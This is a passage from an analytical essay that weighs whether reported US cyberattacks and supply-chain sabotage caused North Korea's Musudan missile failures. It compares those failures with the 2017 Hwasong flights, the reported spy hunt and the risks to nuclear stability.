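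An attack may have got part of the way to the missiles. Costin Raiu, an analyst at the security company Kaspersky Lab, said unnamed contacts had told him that software related to Stuxnet infected a computer in North Korea in March or April 2010. The story as a whole rests on a few anonymous officials, and Rosenzweig, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, cautioned at the time that it was "lightly sourced".

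If the story is right, it partly supports the sceptics on access. But the target was the nuclear programme, not the missiles, and the attempt took place about six years before the first Musudan flew. American hackers could have made progress in that time. They also did not have to rely on networks alone. The Diplomat's *Failed North Korean Missile Tests*, by Alexis Lavi and the former intelligence officer Matthew Flug, argued that any such attack would need spies and intercepted communications as well as hacking. An agent inside the programme could carry malware past the isolation that stopped the earlier virus, or could damage a part by hand.

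### Which failures fit

Schilling's best-known objection is that a sensible saboteur would want a missile to fail late in flight, with the wreckage out of reach, because one that explodes in front of North Korean engineers and cameras gives them too many clues. He therefore considered failures on the pad or in the first seconds the least likely to have been caused by a cyberattack.

This argument is persuasive if the aim was to slow the missile's development. But Obama's order reportedly targeted the opening seconds of flight, and a military that wants to stop missiles in a war has good reason to practise stopping them early, even if a test failure leaves evidence. Schilling's technical argument, that software probably cannot make the explosive parts explode, is stronger because it does not depend on the attacker's motives.

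The table compares the seven failures with the kinds of sabotage that could have caused them. "Defective part" covers both parts that saboteurs planted and parts made on a hacked machine.

| Launch | Reported failure | Sabotage that could look like this | Ordinary fault that could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veered off course or burned; accounts differ | Guidance or test computers if it veered; defective part if it burned | Unstable design; engine fault |
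| 2 | Crashed within seconds | Guidance, test computers or defective part | Unstable design; engine fault |
| 3 | Unknown | Any | Any |
| 4 | Exploded on its launcher (unconfirmed) | Defective part | Engine or fuel-system fault |
| 5 | Broke up about 150 km downrange | Guidance or defective part | Structural, engine or guidance fault |
| 7 and 8 | Exploded soon after liftoff | Defective part | Engine or fuel-system fault |

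Defective parts remain the most plausible route because they are consistent with every failure and don't require getting code into an isolated missile. Malware in the guidance or launch equipment is possible but unlikely for launches 1, 2 and 5. Jamming is the hardest to judge because the Times disclosed so little, but it is a poor explanation for the failure of a missile that steers itself.

Launch 5 comes closest to the late failure Schilling would expect from a careful saboteur, but launch 6 flew well from the same area two hours later. Malware in software or launch equipment that the two missiles shared would probably have affected both, whereas a bad part, planted or not, could easily have been in only one.

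## Who could tell, and did it slow North Korea?

The Americans who carried out the attacks were best placed to know whether one had worked, but apparently they could not tell. The Times reported in April 2017 that this was true even inside U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which ran the operation. According to Sanger's book *The Perfect Weapon* (2018), the few officials who knew of the programme speculated after each failure, asking, "Was this because of us?"

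### What each side could see

The operators knew what they had tried, but could not easily tell whether it had worked. Someone who plants a faulty part loses track of it once it enters the supply chain. The Jerusalem Post's *White House accelerates secret program to sabotage Iran missiles*, a summary of later Times reporting on Iran, explains that it is almost impossible to know whether such a part ends up in a particular launcher. Someone who sends malware or a jamming signal may know that it was sent, but not that it made the missile fail, and the wreckage that might show the cause usually sinks. The operators could have compared the launches they attacked with any they left alone, which would be a fairer test than an outsider's count, but the Times reported no such comparison, and eight launches is a very small sample.

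North Korea's engineers had cameras at the launch site and the wreckage of any missile that came down on land. Schilling, in 38 North, thought that when parts failed on the ground, the engineers could trace them to the machines that had made them. Patricia Lewis and Beyza Unal, in their Chatham House commentary, thought a country might never learn whether a design flaw, a common malfunction or a cyberattack had caused its launch to fail. Both views can be right. Engineers may find a cracked valve in the wreckage and replace it in the next missile without being able to tell whether a saboteur or a careless supplier cracked it.

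Outside analysts had flight paths from military trackers, satellite images and whatever photographs North Korea released, and occasionally they learned more. Hinchliffe (2018), in *How North Korea May Have Accidentally Crashed A Missile In Its Own City*, reports that the missile that failed on 29 April 2017 came down in the North Korean city of Tokchon, and that an American government source attributed the crash to engine failure. That is more than anyone has said publicly about most of the Musudan failures, but it doesn't explain why the engine failed.

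The Stuxnet attack on Iran was much easier to attribute, but only after its code escaped by accident. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2019), Sanger said the Iranians spent two years wondering whether bad parts or bad engineers were wrecking their centrifuges. Then the code got onto a worker's computer, and in the summer of 2010 it spread across the internet. Analysts who took it apart found that it acted only on systems with 164 machines attached, the number in each group of Iran's centrifuges. Sanger and Broad had no such code to examine in the North Korean case.

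Iran was also an easier target. On the American radio programme Fresh Air in March 2017, Sanger pointed out that the centrifuges sat in a fixed plant, so attackers who failed one day could rework the code and try again the next week. An attack on a missile at launch has only seconds to work.

### What the testimony is worth

The most confident verdict comes from the interview CNN quoted, in which Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, described a "very strong belief" that the US had succeeded. But if the operators could not identify their own successes, he probably could not either.

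Woodward's verdict deserves more weight, because officials who wanted credit for the programme would be unlikely to volunteer that its success rate was "mixed". In Axios' *U.S. anti-missile cyber defense could be less effective than claimed*, Frank O'Donnell took that verdict as a sign that American commanders had oversold such weapons. But even a mixed success rate means that somebody counted successes, which the Times described as nearly impossible. Perhaps Woodward's sources counted an attack as a success if it got into the targeted system, which operators might be able to confirm, whether or not it brought down a missile.

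On Fresh Air, Sanger said there was "certainly circumstantial evidence" that the programme had been effective, but that it was very hard to say what had gone wrong in any given launch. He said North Korea seemed to "detect or suspect" what was happening. In January 2019 he went further, telling a Carnegie Council audience that Kim Jong Un had eventually figured it out and switched to a different missile technology. He said this briefly, in answer to a question about resilience, and gave no new evidence for the stronger claim.

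Some of the people who talked to reporters may also have had reasons to exaggerate. Schiller and Hayes asked who had leaked the story and why. They wondered whether it was a move in the Trump administration's policy review, an attempt to spread paranoia inside the missile programme or a way to impress allies, but admitted that they did not know. The Times suggested that, after billions of dollars of spending on cyberweapons, a success against North Korea, "real or imagined", could become an argument for spending more. These possible motives don't make the claims false, but nobody who made the claims named a launch that the United States had spoiled, so there is little evidence to offset the doubt the motives raise.

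### What North Korea flew next

The programme's advocates claimed to Sanger and Broad that it had delayed North Korea by several years. That could be true even if nobody can say which launches it spoiled. On Fresh Air at the end of March 2017, Sanger said that most of the best estimates had North Korea another three to five years away from a missile that could cross the Pacific. North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile about three months later, on 4 July.

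According to Sanger's book, Kim suspended the Musudan tests after October 2016. The next long-range missiles used a different engine, a variant of the Soviet RD-250, which has two thrust chambers fed by one pump. Wertz and Lewis report that North Korea ran this engine on a test stand in September 2016 and again on 18 March 2017, a date Kim celebrated as the "March 18 Revolution".

The table lists the 2017 flights of the missiles that used it. The Hwasong-12 results come mainly from CSIS's *Hwasong-12 (KN-17)*, with dates converted to Seoul time where necessary. A US government source identified all three missiles that failed in April as Hwasong-12s in The Diplomat's *North Korea Tested Its New Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile 3 Times in April* (2017). Earlier reports had described the first two as a new type of Scud.

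| Date in Seoul, 2017 | Missile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Hwasong-12 | Spun out of control; flew 60 km |
| 16 April | Hwasong-12 | Exploded seconds after launch |
| 29 April | Hwasong-12 | Engine failed; crashed in Tokchon |
| 14 May | Hwasong-12 | Flew 787 km on a very steep path, rising to 2,111 km |
| 4 July | Hwasong-14 (intercontinental) | Flew successfully on a very steep path |
| 28 July | Hwasong-14 (intercontinental) | Flew successfully on a very steep path |
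| 29 August | Hwasong-12 | Flew 2,700 km, passing over Japan |
| 15 September | Hwasong-12 | Flew 3,700 km, passing over Japan |
| 29 November | Hwasong-15 (intercontinental) | Flew successfully on a very steep path |

Some of these successes need qualifying. CSIS counts the 29 August flight as a success, but the missile broke into three pieces and fell well short of its 4,000 km range, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Hwasong-12 Launch* (2017). The intercontinental missiles went almost straight up and came down nearby, so they did not fully test whether a warhead would survive re-entry at full range. Still, none of the missiles in the table exploded or crashed soon after launch after April, whereas most of the Musudans had.

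These dates limit how much delay the failed flights could have caused. If the Musudan had worked the first time, in April 2016, North Korea would have had a proven missile of this class 13 months before the Hwasong-12's first success. A delay of several years would have to come mostly from problems that outsiders could not see, such as parts that kept failing in ground tests. Schilling thought cyberattacks might be slowing North Korea through problems like these, but he did not expect them to delay it by more than a few years.

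### Three ways to read the change of engine

Sabotage may never have mattered, and the Musudan may have failed because it was a difficult design that North Korea tested in a hurry. If so, the next new missile should also have failed at first and then improved, whatever engine it used. The Hwasong-12 roughly fit this pattern, failing three times in less than four weeks and then flying well 15 days after the third failure. The Diplomat suggested that the first missile's spin might indicate a stability problem, and that engineers probably changed something before the May flight. On 19 April, before any Hwasong-12 had succeeded, Lewis predicted that the engineers would either fix their failing missiles or move on to more promising designs.

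In Sanger's 2019 account, sabotage worked until North Korea adapted. If so, the failures should have stopped after Kim discovered the sabotage and changed whatever the Americans were exploiting. The new engine looks like such a change, but North Korea began work on it too early for it to have been a response to that discovery. In January 2016, three months before the first Musudan flight, the U.S. Treasury Department announced that Iranian technicians had travelled to North Korea "within the past several years" to work on an 80-ton rocket booster. North Korea used the same "80 ton" label for the engine it tested in September 2016. That test also came before the last two Musudan failures and before the first reports that Kim suspected sabotage.

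Kim could also have adapted by changing suppliers, inspecting parts or tightening computer security. The Times wrote in April 2017 that North Korea had become better at defending itself, and that its new solid-fuel missiles were failing less often. A better test would have been another series of Musudan launches with carefully checked parts, but North Korea abandoned the missile. If sabotage had caused most of the failures, most of those launches should have succeeded.

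Sabotage may have backfired by hastening North Korea's move to a better design. Kim had planned to build intercontinental missiles around the Musudan's engine. If American interference helped to wreck the Musudan, it may have persuaded him to give up sooner on a poor engine and concentrate on a good one. We would then expect North Korea to shift its effort during the failures or soon after them, and the September engine test fits. But Wertz and Lewis think North Korea had already moved to better technology for its intercontinental missiles by around April 2016. The old engine sat inside the fuel tank, which made it hard to use in clusters, so Kim had reason to abandon it anyway. Failures caused by bad engineering would also have pushed him to switch.

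The first reading is the simplest because it assumes only ordinary engineering trouble. The other two assume that sabotage caused some of the Musudan's failures, and nothing about the later launches supports that. The 2017 record is harder to reconcile with a sabotage programme that was still working well. The Times reported that Trump's administration had taken up the programme with enthusiasm, yet North Korea flew two kinds of intercontinental missile within a year of his inauguration.

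Analysts also disagree about where the new engine came from. Michael Elleman, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued that North Korea had acquired it from a foreign source, because no other country had gone from medium-range to intercontinental missiles so quickly. Pollack replied in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that this analysis contained crucial mistakes. An American official also said that intelligence suggested North Korea could make the engines itself.

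If Elleman was right, ready-made engines would have bypassed the North Korean factories and parts suppliers that saboteurs had the best chance of reaching. That would help explain how North Korea escaped sabotage, but an experienced foreign factory would probably have built better engines with or without sabotage. If the official was right, North Korean factories were making working engines by 2017, and any sabotage of that production had either failed or no longer mattered.

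### Should Iran's missiles have failed too?

Lewis proposed Iran's missiles as another test. He argued that North Korea and Iran worked together so closely on missiles that the United States probably could not hack one country's without hacking the other's, and that Iran's were not failing in flight.

The comparison is unusually direct for the Musudan. Wertz and Lewis cite a report in the German newspaper Bild that North Korea sold Iran 18 Musudans, and they describe Iran's Khorramshahr as a variant of the same design. Iran tested a Khorramshahr on 29 January 2017, according to CSIS's *US Imposes Sanctions on Iran in Response to Ballistic Missile Test*, three months after the last Musudan failure.

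But two countries can share a design without sharing suppliers, machine tools or test computers. Doctored valves sent to Pyongyang would not affect missiles in Iran. The comparison could also count against the sceptics, because if Iran made the design work, design faults become a weaker explanation for North Korea's failures. Even that would be weak evidence, because Iran often heavily modifies the missiles it gets from North Korea.

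Lewis's premise also looks less secure since the Times reported in 2019 that an effort to put faulty parts into Iran's supply chains dated back to the Bush administration. Israel Defense's *Does the US Have a Secret Plan to Sabotage Iran’s Missile Program?* noted that Iran had failed to launch two satellites shortly before the Times's report appeared. The number of failures is weak evidence that the sabotage had an effect, for the same reasons as with the Musudan.

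The Iranian case includes one piece of physical evidence. A former senior official said that a short-range Iranian-made missile had landed in Baghdad's Green Zone without detonating, and that it contained a part the Americans had sabotaged. If the official was right, sabotaged parts can end up in finished missiles, though the part may not be why this one failed to detonate.

On 20 March 2026 Iran fired two intermediate-range missiles at Diego Garcia, the British and American base in the Indian Ocean, more than 2,000 miles from Iran's coast. Both missed. In the Pacific Research Institute's *A New Phase of the North Korean Threat*, Bruce Bechtol, who has written a book on the partnership between Iran and North Korea, identified them as Khorramshahrs. The misses alone add little evidence about sabotage, because the missiles' design or American defences could also have caused them.

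### The reported spy hunt

If Kim believed the US was sabotaging his missiles, that belief could have slowed North Korea even if no missile was affected. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, thought that disrupting tests would be an effective way to stop North Korea's intercontinental missile programme, and experts told the Times that the best way to slow a programme was to make its engineers hunt for the causes of failures. Engineers who suspect sabotage may distrust good parts and good colleagues, and they lose as much time whether or not the suspicion is correct.

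Sanger and Broad wrote that Kim "was widely reported" to have ordered an investigation into American sabotage in the autumn of 2016. The widespread reports trace back to a single group of defectors in Seoul, North Korea Intellectuals Solidarity. The group relied on one unnamed source, according to NK News' *Kim Jong Un to investigate espionage linked to failed missile launch*.

According to IBTimes UK's *North Korea's Kim Jong-un orders probe into two recent missile launch failures*, the group's director said that a 60-member team under Kim Won Hong, the minister of state security, would start investigating on 1 November. The authorities had banned people involved in the launches from travelling and confiscated their phones. They suspected that spies had tampered with imported parts.

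The accounts cited here don't link North Korea's reported execution of senior security officials to missiles. Sanger and Broad invite readers to make that connection by mentioning, in the same sentence as the investigation, that Kim Jong Un had just executed them. South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers in February 2017 that North Korea had executed five officials from Kim Won Hong's ministry, and South Korea's government had confirmed his dismissal. The alleged offence was making false reports to Kim Jong Un. *N. Korea Executes 5 Senior Security Officials* (2017), an agency report carried by Khaosod English, noted that nobody had explained what the false reports were and that South Korean intelligence had a spotty record on such matters.

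Even if the investigation took place as described, it is not evidence of sabotage. Kim knew about Stuxnet and how many of his missiles had failed, and roughly the same facts had made Sanger and Broad suspicious. The investigation also caused no obvious delay. North Korea ran the new engine again less than five months after the investigation reportedly began, and the Hwasong-12 flew successfully eight weeks after that. A thorough check of imported parts might even have helped the engineers by catching ordinary defects.

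### A nuclear state unsure of its weapons

Doubt about whether missiles will work is useful to Washington during a test programme but could be dangerous in a crisis. Amy Zegart, an intelligence scholar at Stanford who had no inside knowledge of the operation, told the Times that in 30 years "we may decide it was a very, very dangerous thing to do". In Nextgov's *Is It Wise to Foil North Korea’s Nuclear Tests With Cyberattacks?* (2017), the historian Vince Houghton contrasted North Korea with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons when Stuxnet hit it. He argued that a country that already has them, and expects to lose them at any moment, may use them first.

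Panda writes in *Pentagon's goal of stopping enemy missiles before they're launched* that secrecy makes this worse. Kim would know if the United States had bombed his missiles, but he cannot know whether it has interfered with their guidance or with the factories that make them. Patricia Lewis and Unal thought it hardly mattered whether the attacks were real or a bluff, because believing they were possible was enough to undermine a government's confidence.

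Doubt could also make Kim more cautious, because he would have less reason to start a war with missiles that might not fly. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether he thought an American attack was already coming. If he did, waiting would look worse than firing missiles that might fail.

The attacker can also misjudge the weapon. Patricia Lewis and Unal warned that false confidence in a cyberweapon could lead a government to send the wrong signals. Sanger and Broad reported that strategists feared a country might risk striking first if it thought it had secretly disabled an enemy's arsenal. The operators' uncertainty makes this danger more serious. If they could not tell which of the 2016 failures they had caused, they had little basis for telling a president how many missiles the same methods would stop in a war.

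James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, expected the operation to alarm China and Russia as well, since both had long feared American cyberattacks on their own arsenals. China might respond by dispersing control of its nuclear weapons, which would make American interference harder. Acton still thought the attacks might be worth that risk if they slowed North Korea's programme.
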